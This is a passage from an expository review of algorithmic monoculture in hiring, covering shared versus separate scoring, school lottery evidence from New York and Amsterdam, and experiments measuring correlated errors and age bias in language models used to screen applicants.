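The bound also weakens if rankings are systematically wrong, as they may be when a model is biased against a group. If the correct order of two candidates can be as little as 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong order, the bound becomes 1 + 1/(1 − δ)². This is about 2.6 for δ = 0.2 and 5 for δ = 0.5. With no limit on how wrong rankings can be, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of employers.

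### Why imposing a shared score can do more damage

Peng and Garg's results seem to conflict with this bound. When there are many employers, they can select almost perfectly with separate scores but do little better than a lottery with an equally noisy shared score. Suppose one applicant in a hundred is worth 1, the others are worth nothing, and there are places for one in a hundred. The average hire could then be worth nearly 1 under separate scores but barely more than 0.01 under a shared one.

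Peng and Garg's employers must all use the shared score, whereas the price of anarchy applies to employers who use a shared ranking only if it serves them better than the alternatives. The price of anarchy also compares the equilibrium with the best use of the available rankings, not with perfect hiring. If the only available ranking is a bad shared one, the price of anarchy is therefore exactly 1, however poor the hires.

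In the earlier market with 25 employers, an employer might abandon an imposed score because it could hire better applicants with its own. When all 25 share a score, the average true value of their hires is 0.67. If one employer switches to its own equally accurate score while the other 24 continue to share, its hires average about 0.80, because the shared score has rejected many good applicants whom no other employer is pursuing. Even if its own score's errors were twice as large as the shared score's, its hires would average about 0.73.

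A good applicant rejected because of the shared score would benefit too. Someone with a true value of 0.8 whom all the other employers had turned down would have about a one-in-four chance of an offer from the employer that switched.

Hedden and Raghavan rely on this kind of market pressure when they argue that a shared score can't do severe harm for long. If the score ranks many good people too low, somebody can profit by finding them, so a shared score that stays in use must be accurate enough to leave newcomers little to gain. The argument is plausible but has gaps. Kleinberg and colleagues proved their bound for employers with one opening each and candidates who accept any offer, and they leave open whether a similar bound holds in Peng and Garg's market. Employers may also not notice that they are missing good people, because they rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed.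 A small firm may have no affordable alternative to the vendor's product.

### Pooling separate scores

Instead of choosing between a shared score and separate ones, employers could combine their separate scores into a single *ensemble* and all use that. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 1,000 candidates, whose true values came from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in each score was also Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.5. They compared three arrangements:

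- All employers use one ordinary shared score with a single error per candidate.
- Each employer uses its own score with its own error.
- All employers use the average of their separate scores.

They ran each arrangement in two kinds of market. In one, employers took turns hiring a single candidate each, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's game. In the other, each employer had ten places, candidates had random preferences, and Gale and Shapley's procedure matched them. On average over 1,000 runs, the ensemble produced the best hires in both markets for every number of employers tested. Separate scores did nearly as well, and the ordinary shared score did worse.

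Their measure of quality is 0 for the worst possible set of hires and 1 for the best. The middle column below shows its values in a very large market with 25 employers and the same distributions. The last column shows its values if half of the variance of each employer's error is common to all of them.

| | Errors unrelated | Half of the error variance in common |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shared score | 0.947 | 0.947 |
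| 25 separate scores | about 0.98 | about 0.96 |
| Ensemble of the 25 scores | 0.998 | 0.970 |

Separate scores contain all the information that the ensemble uses, but the market uses it less efficiently because only a candidate's highest score counts. When noise is Gaussian, the average score is more reliable than the highest. The average of 25 errors has a standard deviation of 0.1, while the highest of them has one of about 0.25. Averaging can't remove errors that all the employers make, and these reduce the ensemble's advantage over the ordinary shared score by more than half.

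An ensemble could help applicants a great deal because it is both accurate and shared. Hedden and Raghavan point out that in Peng and Garg's market, a vendor could give each applicant the highest of their separate scores. The same people would get jobs as under separate scores, because an applicant's highest score already determines whether they get one. But each of them would have offers from every employer and so would get their first choice.

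Combining data sources and models across employers may cost too much, an objection Hedden and Raghavan raise themselves. Someone has to collect the data, clean it and build the models. If one employer gives a personality test and another searches applicants' social media, each source may add too little to the other to justify using both everywhere. To build an ensemble from hiring managers' judgments, a vendor would have to ask every manager about every applicant, which would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. Applicants might also have to take tests for employers that never asked for them.

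Employers also have little reason to contribute information to an ensemble. A firm that has found a good way to spot overlooked applicants gains from it only while its rivals don't use it. Hedden and Raghavan answer the cost objection with the market-pressure argument, but that argument supports the view that employers will seek separate information rather than pool it. An ensemble seems most likely where one vendor already holds several kinds of data on the same applicants.

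### Learning about unfamiliar applicants

The analysis so far assumes that a score's quality does not depend on past hiring. In practice, a vendor learns from results, mostly about the kinds of people its clients have hired. Hedden and Raghavan think this leads to perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture.

Hedden and Raghavan model hiring as a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and sees only the result of the option chosen. A good strategy *exploits* the option that looks best so far but also *explores* the others in case one of them is better. Hedden and Raghavan assume that everyone is greedy, meaning that they always take the option with the best average record. Few recruiters would hire a candidate who looks worse in order to gather data for others.

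Suppose there are two kinds of applicant, familiar and unfamiliar, and that 60% of familiar hires and 70% of unfamiliar hires would do well. Employers start with a record of five hires of each kind, in which three familiar hires and two unfamiliar ones did well. By chance, two or fewer of five unfamiliar hires do well about 16% of the time. Greedy employers now choose only familiar applicants, so the record for unfamiliar ones stays at two out of five unless the average for familiar applicants falls to 40%. The chance that this ever happens is less than one in five.

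Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 choices between two options with randomly drawn success rates. Under monoculture, everyone adds to a single record and chooses by it. Under polyculture, people belong to separate groups that start from the same few observations and then see only their own group's results. All the data taken together indicated the wrong option more often under monoculture, and such failures became rarer as the number of groups increased.

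They also proved that monoculture fails more often given enough choices. A greedy group eventually settles on one option for good. If a group with a given start has an 80% chance of settling on the worse option, a single shared record leads everyone there 80% of the time, but five separate groups all settle there only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If at least one group settles on each option, the combined data on both keep growing and eventually show which is better.

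This result concerns what society could know, not how well people choose, because groups that settle on the worse option stay with it unless somebody combines the records and tells them what they show.

Hiring also differs from the two-option problem because two employers can't hire the same person. If 20 employers agree on a ranking, they still have to hire 20 different people, including some they know little about. Hedden and Raghavan therefore ran another simulation, with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, in which employers took turns choosing from the candidates still available. Under monoculture, all the employers started with the same five observations of each candidate, and under polyculture, each had its own five.

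Polyculture still did better for every number of employers. Its hires came closer to the best possible, and the combined data misclassified fewer candidates at the end. An ensemble, which gave every employer all of the starting observations, led to much better hires than either monoculture or polyculture and misclassified about as few candidates as polyculture. But the simulation assumes that all employers see how everyone's hires perform, so it compares shared and separate starting information. We can learn little from it about employers who keep their personnel records private for years.

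The danger is greatest for applicants with short or unusual records, such as people with foreign qualifications or a first job in a new field. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of a platform where the first few recruiters happen to scroll past someone's profile. The platform may treat this as a sign of low quality and show the profile to fewer recruiters, so the person gets fewer chances to correct the impression. With separate records, the same bad luck would affect only some employers.

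Several things reduce the danger that a shared score's mistakes about low-ranked applicants go undetected. Large platforms show some lower-ranked results to learn about them. Recruiters who have different tastes or enjoy taking risks produce useful data without intending to. A vendor could also use a rule that raises applicants' scores when their quality is more uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan cite work by Li, Raymond and Bergman on hiring at a Fortune 500 company, where a rule of this kind selected a more diverse set of candidates than rules that ranked people by estimated quality alone. However, the vendor's clients would have to accept some hires who look slightly worse today to get a better score later.

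### Several offers and wages

A shared score gives successful applicants more offers. In the example with 25 employers, everyone who gets a job under the shared score has 25 offers. Under separate scores, successful applicants average about seven, and those near the bottom of the successful group may have only one. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that applicants with several offers could bargain for higher wages, since replacing someone who declines can be costly.

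It is unclear how much bargaining power an unemployed applicant would gain from several offers, because most economic research on competing offers concerns people who already have a job and receive an offer from elsewhere. Employers usually also take several offers as evidence that an applicant is good, but the offers add no such evidence if an employer knows that its rivals rely on the same score. Under a shared score, the applicants just below the cutoff have no offers, so an employer facing high demands could easily turn to one of them.

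Shared algorithms might hold wages down if employers used them to set pay. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo et al., 2025) finds that consumers do worse when competing firms' pricing algorithms are more closely correlated. Firms may accept less accurate predictions to coordinate, especially when consumers are sensitive to price. The paper models consumer prices, and whether the same would happen with wages is an open question.

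In Baek and colleagues' example with two employers, naive employers compete for the same applicants, so everyone who passes the interview gets two offers and can use one to negotiate the other. In equilibrium, many more applicants get a job, but none of them has a second offer.

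## Evidence from school lotteries

Popular schools often have more applicants than places and no reason to prefer one applicant to another, so many school systems draw lots. They can give each pupil one random number that counts at every school (single tie-breaking) or a separate number at each school (multiple tie-breaking).

Both rules fit the model in which a score is true value plus noise. If all pupils have the same true value, their scores differ only by noise, so each score is a lottery number. Giving a pupil one number for all schools corresponds to a shared score, and giving a separate number at each school corresponds to independent scores. Each school's cutoff is also a lottery number, as in *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Assignments with Endogenous School Priorities* (2026). Castera and colleagues treat these lotteries as the special case of their model in which colleges have no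 preferences between students.

Lottery numbers contain no information about pupils under either rule, and any group of pupils suits a school as well as any other group. The rules differ only in whether a pupil with a bad number at one school also has a bad number at the next, so comparing them isolates the effect of correlation on applicants.

Pupils' preference lists are also better evidence of what they want than job applications are. Most of these systems use Gale and Shapley's procedure, in which a pupil who can list enough schools gains nothing by misstating their order of preference. The test is imperfect because many schools give priority to siblings of current pupils and some rank applicants themselves, so the lottery only breaks ties at those schools.

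### New York

In 2003–04, the economists Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth helped New York City's Department of Education redesign the system that places more than 90,000 pupils a year in public high schools. They describe the work in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences* (2009). Officials thought fairness required giving each pupil a new lottery number at each programme. The economists suggested a single number for all programmes, but the officials remained unconvinced until they saw both rules applied to the ranked lists of programmes that pupils had submitted.

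The paper gives detailed results for 78,728 pupils who applied in 2006–07. The researchers kept the lists fixed, drew lottery numbers 250 times under each rule and averaged the outcomes:

| | Single number | Separate numbers |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 32,105 (40.8%) | 29,850 (37.9%) |
| Third choice or better | 55,681 (70.7%) | 54,272 (68.9%) |
| Seventh choice or better | 70,143 (89.1%) | 70,141 (89.1%) |
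| No place | 5,613 (7.1%) | 5,427 (6.9%) |

Using a single lottery number for each pupil, rather than a separate number at each school, gave 2,255 more pupils their first choice but left 187 more without a place. The single number's advantage shrinks further down pupils' lists, and separate numbers do better from the eighth choice on. New York adopted the single number.

The totals don't show how much a single lottery number matters to each pupil. *Rules, Choice, and Chance* (2026) sorted New York pupils by their number. In the luckiest tenth, 71.8% got their first choice and 1.5% got no place. In the unluckiest tenth, 13.3% got their first choice and 44.1% got no place. In Chile, which draws a separate number for each school, the share getting their first choice was only 16 percentage points lower in the unluckiest tenth than in the luckiest. Chile and New York may also differ in how scarce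 good places are, so the lottery rule may not explain the whole gap.

### Why the advantage reverses

Peng and Garg link their theorem on first choices to earlier results on lotteries, including those of Ashlagi and colleagues (2019) and Arnosti (2023). In *The Performance of School Assignment Mechanisms in Practice*, de Haan, Gautier and colleagues (2015) refer to Arnosti's theory and explain the reversal further down the list. Pupils who miss their first choice have drawn a bad number there. Under a single number, they keep it for their second choice. Under separate numbers, they draw again and will probably do better, so they often take a place from someone who had put that school first.

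An example with invented numbers shows when this leaves fewer pupils without a place. East and West are popular schools, each with places for 30% of pupils, and South has room for everyone who wants it. Each pupil lists two schools. A quarter list East then West, a quarter West then East, a quarter East then South, and a quarter West then South.

With a single number between 0 and 1, the cutoff at both popular schools is 0.4. Everyone above it gets their first choice. Of the 40% below it, half get into South and the other half, who listed only popular schools, get nothing. With separate numbers, the cutoff rises to about 0.52:

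| | First choice | Second choice | No place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Separate numbers | 47.5% | 38.7% | 13.8% |

East and West take 60% of pupils under both rules, but South takes 26% when pupils have a separate lottery number for each school and only 20% when they have a single number. With separate numbers, pupils who listed two popular schools get a second draw, and some of the pupils they displace go to South instead. This helps pupils with risky lists and hurts pupils with a safe second choice, who are certain of a place either way but get their first choice less often.

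The trade-off depends on how scarce places are. If South had room for only 10% of pupils, every school would be full and 30% of pupils would get no place under either rule. A single lottery number would still give more pupils their first choice, and separate numbers would have no offsetting advantage. If East and West each had room for half of the pupils, nobody would lose a lottery and the rules would give identical results. Separate numbers leave fewer pupils without a place only when popular schools are full while others have empty places.

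When pupils list more schools, the harm from using a single lottery number is that more of them get a low choice, rather than that more go without a place. If all pupils in the original example added the missing school as their third choice, everyone would get a place, but 20% would get their third choice under a single number, compared with 13.8% under separate numbers. This agrees with Castera and colleagues' result that correlation doesn't affect the number of students placed if everyone lists every college. New York capped lists at 12 schools, but in each year of the new system between 72% and 80% of applicants listed fewer, so the cap doesn't explain why most lists were short.

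### Amsterdam's two rules

Amsterdam has used both rules. Until 2014, pupils applied to one secondary school, and those who lost its lottery could choose only among schools that still had places. In 2013, de Haan and colleagues asked families which schools they would choose if no school held a lottery. Families could list up to ten schools, giving 100 points to their favourite and fewer to the others according to how much they liked them.

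De Haan and colleagues analysed the 1,923 pupils bound for the pre-university track, 64% of whom replied. For the rest, they used answers from similar pupils who had applied to the same school. They then simulated each system 3,600 times. With a single lottery number, 89.2% of pupils got their favourite school, compared with 83.3% with separate numbers. Separate numbers gave more pupils one of their top two schools (97.1%, compared with 95.6%) and left fewer with their fourth choice or worse (0.5%, compared with about 2%).

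The points measure how much pupils like a school as well as how they rank it. Pupils got schools worth an average of 93.8 points with a single lottery number and 93.4 with separate ones. If points are comparable between pupils, the extra first choices under a single number slightly outweigh the extra bad results. Only four of the 29 schools had too many applicants that year, which limited how far the averages could differ. In the published version, de Haan, Gautier and colleagues (2023) found that Gale and Shapley's procedure gave higher average welfare than the old system, in which pupils made strategic mistakes.

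After seeing the results, the school boards unanimously chose separate numbers, mainly because this spread the "pain" of the shortage at popular schools more equally. The new system caused an uproar when they first used it in 2015.

When pupils get a separate lottery number at each school, two of them can each end up with a place that the other prefers. Gautier, de Haan and colleagues (2015) illustrate this in *Simulatie analyse matching en plaatsing voortgezet onderwijs Amsterdam 2015* with three pupils and three schools that have one place each. Henk and Piet both put school A first, and Kees puts B first. Piet beats Henk in the lottery at A, so Henk moves to B and beats Kees there. Kees then moves to A and beats Piet, who ends up at C. Henk and Kees would both gain by swapping, but the swap would give Henk the place at A ahead of Piet, who also wanted it and had a better number there.

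If schools allowed such swaps, pupils would have a reason to list popular schools they didn't want, to have something to trade. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues proved more generally that if a rule improves on the lottery's results for some pupils without making any worse off, it can't also guarantee that honest lists are best.

Of the 7,510 pupils in 2015, 1,949 missed their first choice, and Gautier and colleagues calculated that 739 of them could have moved up their lists by swapping. Parents went to court for the right to swap. The *Position paper voor aangepaste matching*, which argued for giving each pupil a single lottery number for all schools, reported that the judge understood the reason for the ban on swapping, but that it was hard to explain to parents and pupils. Almost no such swaps arise with a single number, and Amsterdam adopted that system in 2016.

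Gautier and colleagues also ran both rules 1,000 times on the real lists from 2015. Over all tracks, a single number raised the share of pupils who got their first choice from 73.6% to 82.0%, or by about 630 pupils. The share placed outside their top five rose from 1.5% to 2.6%, or by about 80 pupils, and the share placed at random, because no school on their list had room, rose from 0.9% to 1.6%. The effect was largest in the tracks where pupils wanted the same few schools:

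| Track | First choice: separate → single | Outside top five: separate → single | Placed at random: separate → single |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-university | 62.1% → 80.5% | 1.6% → 3.7% | 0.8% → 2.2% |
| General secondary | 70.5% → 77.3% | 2.7% → 3.7% | 1.5% → 2.4% |
| Pre-vocational, middle level | 88.3% → 88.4% | 0.2% → 0.2% | 0.2% → 0.2% |

The researchers also tried giving each pupil one lottery number for each cluster of schools that often appear on the same lists. This gave 77.7% of pupils their first choice and placed 2.1% outside their top five. Both figures fell between the results for a single shared number and those for separate numbers at each school.

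The actual results moved as the simulation predicted. Van der Klaauw and Oosterbeek (2020), in *Naar een bestendig plaatsingssysteem voor VO scholen in Amsterdam*, report that 62.9% of pre-university pupils got their first choice in 2015 and 81.5% in 2016. The popular schools were 288 places short of taking everyone who put them first in 2015 and 275 short in 2016, yet the number of pupils who missed their first choice fell from 764 to 371. Many of those who missed out in 2015 had lost their place to someone who ranked the school lower. The city also changed its priority rules in 2016, so the lottery may not account for the whole improvement.

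These figures rest on the assumption that families know which school is best for their child. Van der Klaauw and Oosterbeek cite a study of earlier Amsterdam lotteries that casts some doubt on this. Among pupils with test scores below 549 out of 550, those who lost the lottery for a school offering only the pre-university track and went to a broader school were more likely to earn the pre-university diploma than those who won.

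The single number brought back the problem the boards had wanted to avoid, because a pupil with a bad number is at the back of the queue at every school. In 2018, Amsterdam promised a place at a listed school to every pupil who listed enough schools, which meant 12 in the higher tracks. Staff placed the remaining pupils by hand, and schools had to add up to 4% more places for them. Placement by hand was usually better than a place at one's eighth or ninth choice, so pupils could gain by filling the end of their list with popular schools that were sure to be full. Van der Klaauw and Oosterbeek found signs of this in the 2020 lists, and a few schools lowered their stated capacity in advance. The city's rules for 2022–23, the *Bijlage 2 Procesomschrijving Kernprocedure Overstap PO VO*, include a separate step to reduce the number of pupils placed at their last choices.

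### Where hiring differs from a lottery

The lotteries support the prediction that a shared score gives more applicants their first choice, but they also show that it can leave more people without a place. They can't show whether separate scores pick better applicants, because lottery numbers don't measure quality. A second employer that gives a high score to someone the first underrated corrects a mistake, but a pupil's good number at a second school is no more correct than a bad number at the first.

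Lotteries also exaggerate how much separate scoring reduces applicants' chances of getting their first choice, because an applicant's separate lottery numbers are unrelated, while their separate scores all reflect their true value. In the earlier market with 25 employers, separate scores cut the share of applicants who got their first choice from 50% to 14.5%. Separate lottery numbers would have cut it to 2.7%.

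A city also has a duty to find a school for every child, so Amsterdam could add places and placement steps for its unluckiest pupils. No one has a similar duty to applicants whom every employer has rejected.

Bad luck in a school lottery also has nothing to do with the pupil's characteristics, and a pupil who enters a later lottery gets a new number. A hiring model that underrates someone because of an unusual career or a poor performance in a game may do so again at the next employer and in the next job search, as long as the vendor keeps the same model and data.

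## Experiments with language models as recruiters

A city can decide whether a pupil's lottery numbers are identical or unrelated, but employers have no such control over the errors in their scores. If one firm screens résumés with a model from OpenAI and its rival uses one from Anthropic, the two models have probably learned from much of the same text. The errors in their scores may be almost independent or almost identical, and only experiments can show which.

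### Older systems that failed the same people

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, asked whether systems built from the same parts tend to fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every system failed by the share expected if the systems failed independently. On credit and census data, this ratio was usually higher for models trained on the same records than for models trained on different records from the same source, though both sets were about equally accurate. Sharing a *base model*, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. In a test with photographs, models built from scratch failed on the same people more often than models adapted from one base model.

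*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems for recognising speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of a text. On one set of spoken digits, three companies' systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If the errors had been unrelated, all three systems would have failed on the same recording 2.7% of the time, but they did so 12.9% of the time. When a company improved its system, only about 10% of the gains were on items that both rivals also got wrong, though such items made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed.

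Toups and colleagues also compared two dermatologists with two models on the same skin images. Relative to the rates expected if errors were independent, the dermatologists were both right or both wrong even more often than the models were. This supports Hedden and Raghavan's doubt that human evaluators err independently.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Language models made it easier to study shared errors, because hundreds of them have answered the same public test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses answers from two leaderboards. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, runs the first, which supplied 349 models. Stanford's Helm supplied 71, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job postings.

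Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. A Helm question has three wrong answers, so two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. For the résumés, the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings themselves, treated the gap between a model's rating and their own as the model's error, and measured how strongly two models' errors were correlated.

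They then used a regression to find out which features of a pair went with more shared errors:

| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Measure | Same wrong answer | Same wrong answer | Correlation of errors |
| If models erred at random | 12.7% | 33.3% | 0 |
| Typical pair | 42.3% | 60% | about 0.65 |
| Change if both come from one company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02 (may be chance) |
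| Change if both have the same architecture | +7.6 points | – | – |
| Change if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points | +0.09 |

The last row shows that accurate models make more of the same mistakes, even if they come from different companies and have different architectures (the basic design of the network). In 2022, the suspected cause was shared components. On Helm and on the résumés, accuracy mattered more than having the same developer. If employers all choose accurate models, their scores may therefore become more alike even if they use different vendors.

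Company names are also a poor guide to whether models are independent. On about 22% of the questions, both Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were wrong, and they gave the same answer on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. An employer who bought one to differ from a rival using the other might have gained almost nothing.

The amount of excess agreement depends on how often independent models would agree. A third is the right benchmark only if models that err choose each of the three wrong answers equally often. Suppose that, when they erred, independent models chose one wrong answer 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. They would then give the same answer to 53.5% of the questions both got wrong, not far below the 60% on Helm. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) showed that measured excess agreement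 can almost disappear when the analyst changes the benchmark or the set of models and questions.

The résumé figure has a similar weakness. If the researchers misjudged a résumé, every model that judged it correctly will appear to err in the same direction. If the researchers' errors were as large as the models', the measured correlation would be 0.5 even if the models' errors were unrelated. The true correlation between the models' errors is therefore probably below 0.65, though unlikely to be close to zero.

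### A simulated market of employers with language models

Kim and colleagues used the résumé ratings to simulate firms that rank applicants in one of five ways:

- All firms use the same model, drawn at random from the 20.
- Each firm uses a random model from a single company.
- Each firm uses the newest model from one of five companies (Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI).
- Each firm draws any of the 20 models at random.
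- Each firm ranks applicants at random, which makes the rankings unrelated to one another and to the applicants' quality.

In the first simulation, every firm advertises the same job and interviews the top quarter of applicants. If all firms use the same model, three quarters of applicants get no interview, however many firms there are. If 20 firms each rank applicants at random, only 0.3% get none (0.75²⁰). When 20 firms each drew a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview, which is about the share that five or six random rankings would leave out.

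Firms that all used one company's models, or each company's newest, left out slightly more applicants than firms that drew from all 20 models. These differences were small compared with the gap between using any mixture of models and sharing a single one.

Some of the 20% may not have deserved an interview. The résumés came from three fields (general IT, web development, and consulting and finance), so for any given job, most résumés came from another field. The random rankings are also a poor ideal, since they give everyone an interview regardless of qualifications. If all 20 models had been perfectly accurate, they would all have rejected the same 75%. The rate of systemic rejection therefore counts correct rejections as well as mistaken ones.

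The second simulation fixes the number of jobs. Thirty firms have one opening each, 60 applicants have random preferences over the firms, and a stable matching pairs them. Half of the applicants therefore go without a job in every setting. Kim and colleagues averaged results over 1,500 simulated markets for each setting.

To measure the quality of hires, they used a smaller market of 30 applicants and 15 firms for which they had their own ratings. Among the settings with language models, the highest-rated applicants were least likely to get a job when all firms used the same model. Firms that drew different models at random did better, although their models were equally accurate on average. Peng and Garg predicted this effect of sharing a model.

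But the firms with the newest models hired the best applicants, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of a random mixture of models. The newest models' ratings correlated at 0.67 to 0.73 with the researchers' ratings, compared with 0.30 for the weakest of the 20 models. So accuracy can help employers more than diversity does. The simulation doesn't show whether firms would hire better applicants with five good models than with one good model they all share, because the shared model was drawn at random and was often weak. That comparison would matter most to employers choosing between a leading vendor and its rivals.

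Hired applicants liked their jobs best when all firms used the same model and least when rankings were random, with mixtures of models in between. If all firms share a ranking and break ties the same way, applicants in effect take turns choosing a firm, starting with the highest-ranked. Simple arithmetic suggests that their jobs would then average position 3.1 on their preference lists of 30, compared with roughly 13 if the rankings were unrelated. In Peng and Garg's large market, everyone hired under a shared score gets their first choice, but here a firm may have already filled its single opening.

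When a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, chose the applicants' preferences instead, the applicants wanted more of the same jobs and generally got jobs lower on their lists. With these preferences, a mixture of models was hardly better for applicants than random rankings. Peng and Garg's simulations also showed that applicants who want the same jobs gain less from a shared score.

Kim and colleagues also let each applicant apply to between one and 30 randomly chosen firms. With random rankings, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who sent one. When all firms used the same model, they were only about twice as likely. Some advantage remained because firms with one opening have different cutoffs.

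### Whom the models reject together

An average rate of systemic rejection can hide large differences between groups. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open models from ten developers, including Google, Alibaba, IBM and Mistral. They tested each model in a *base* version, which has only learned to predict text, and a version that had gone through *post-training*, the further training that turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions.

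In each test, a model read a vacancy and two short applicant profiles and chose whom to interview. Bone and colleagues built the profiles from data on real vacancies and online career histories in 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. They made ten tests for each occupation and wrote eight versions of one of the two applicants, which differed only in name and graduation year. The name suggested a Black or white man or woman, and the year suggested someone aged 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. Each model version judged each applicant version 20 times, half of them with the profiles in reverse order, for a total of 121,600 decisions per model version.

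A model's average bias is the difference in how often it chose otherwise similar applicants from different groups. Most models slightly favoured Black and female applicants. All ten post-trained models chose older applicants less often, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Post-training widened this gap in eight of the ten models, and by 3.6 points on average across all ten.

Average bias doesn't tell us whether two models reject the same people, so Bone and colleagues measured two further quantities for every pair of models:

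- *Residual correlation* measures agreement about everything except demographics. They averaged each model's choices over the eight versions of an applicant, which cancels the effect of name and age, and then checked whether two models favoured the same applicants.
- *Bias correlation* measures whether names and ages shift two models' choices in the same pattern. They compared each version of an applicant with the young white man in the same test, then rescaled the differences so that only their pattern counted.

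Because of the rescaling, two models can have perfectly correlated biases even if one has an age penalty of 1 point and the other has one of 12. Measuring the damage from the shared pattern also requires the average bias.

Post-training raised the residual correlation by 0.377 on average and the bias correlation by 0.092, so most of the new agreement was about something other than demographics, probably qualifications. Measures of how well an applicant's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the post-trained models'. Residual correlation therefore differs from the correlated errors in Kim and colleagues' study, since it includes cases in which both models rightly prefer the better applicant.

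Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time:

| | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded of the eight groups | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded of the eight groups | 8.3% | 21.7% |

Among the post-trained models, the average exclusion rate was 20.1% for the older groups and 14.5% for the younger ones. The rate would have been about 1% if each model had chosen between the two applicants at random, and about half if all ten had always agreed, because every test has a winner and a loser.

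After post-training, the gap between the most and least excluded groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 points, but the ratio between them fell from 2.9 to 1.8 because exclusion rose for everybody. Whether post-training made exclusion more unequal therefore depends on whether the gap or the ratio matters more, but older applicants clearly face the higher risk.

An applicant counted as excluded has lost to one particular rival under nearly all the models, but might beat a different rival at another firm. Bone and colleagues also ran the experiment with a different question, asking models to rate a single applicant from 1 to 10. Exclusion rates across groups were then 0.4% to 0.9% for base models and 47% to 55% for post-trained ones. Post-training still increased exclusion, and older applicants still did worse. But a rate that is 17% with one question and around 50% with another can't be an estimate of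 how many real applicants would be excluded.

The developer of the Olmo family of models publishes versions from several stages of post-training. The age penalty grew from 5.1 to 10.1 points during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, and hardly changed after that. This stage also made the model respond more to qualifications. These results come from only one family, but they suggest that developers may have trouble improving a model's judgment without also increasing its bias.

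Human employers differ more from one another than language models do. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) cite an experiment by Kline and co-authors in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant who meets a biased firm may be treated more fairly elsewhere, but this is less likely if all the popular models have the same age penalty.

### Whether a different vendor is enough

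Newer experiments suggest that choosing a different developer's model helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge whether claims were true. They use a formula for how often two models are both wrong, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

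*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

When the models came from different families, the correlation averaged 0.26 instead of 0.36. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal states, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The same formula applies to applicants. Suppose that two employers' models each wrongly reject 30% of good applicants. If the employers use the same model, they reject the same 30%. If they use different models whose errors have a correlation of 0.36, the share rejected by both falls to 16.6%, and with a correlation of 0.26 it falls to 14.5%. If the errors were unrelated, it would be 9%. Using different models therefore lowers the share by about 13 points, and choosing one from another family lowers it by only about 2 more.

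The correlation may be even higher for leading commercial models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier work. Forecasting differs from judging résumés, and an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasts wrong, but the gap between models and people is large.

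Language models can disagree about many applicants even when their scores are strongly correlated, because the scores can still fall on different sides of a cutoff. In the résumé-screening study *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models gave differing final judgments on 39% of résumés. The ratings of a typical pair of models in Kim and colleagues' data had a correlation of about 0.64. If three models with normally distributed scores and that correlation each passed half of the applicants, they would disagree about roughly 42% of them. The 39% disagreement in *AutoScreen-FW* therefore shows less independence than it may seem to.

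*Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, also cites a 2025 study by Gorecki and Hardt that found that models differ and that exclusion without recourse is rare. With enough employers, even modest independence between models gives most applicants at least one success. However, correlations between pairs of models are a poor guide to how often applicants are rejected everywhere. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that on open-ended questions they all failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied. They almost never all failed together on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because at least one of the 67 will usually guess the right option. A decision to pass or reject an applicant leaves similar room for luck.

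Employers can also get different results from the same model by using it differently. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) compared two ways of screening 600 constructed résumé-job pairs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one, the model read both documents and scored the match in a single step. In the other, one copy of the model spoke for the applicant and another for the employer, and they exchanged messages before deciding.

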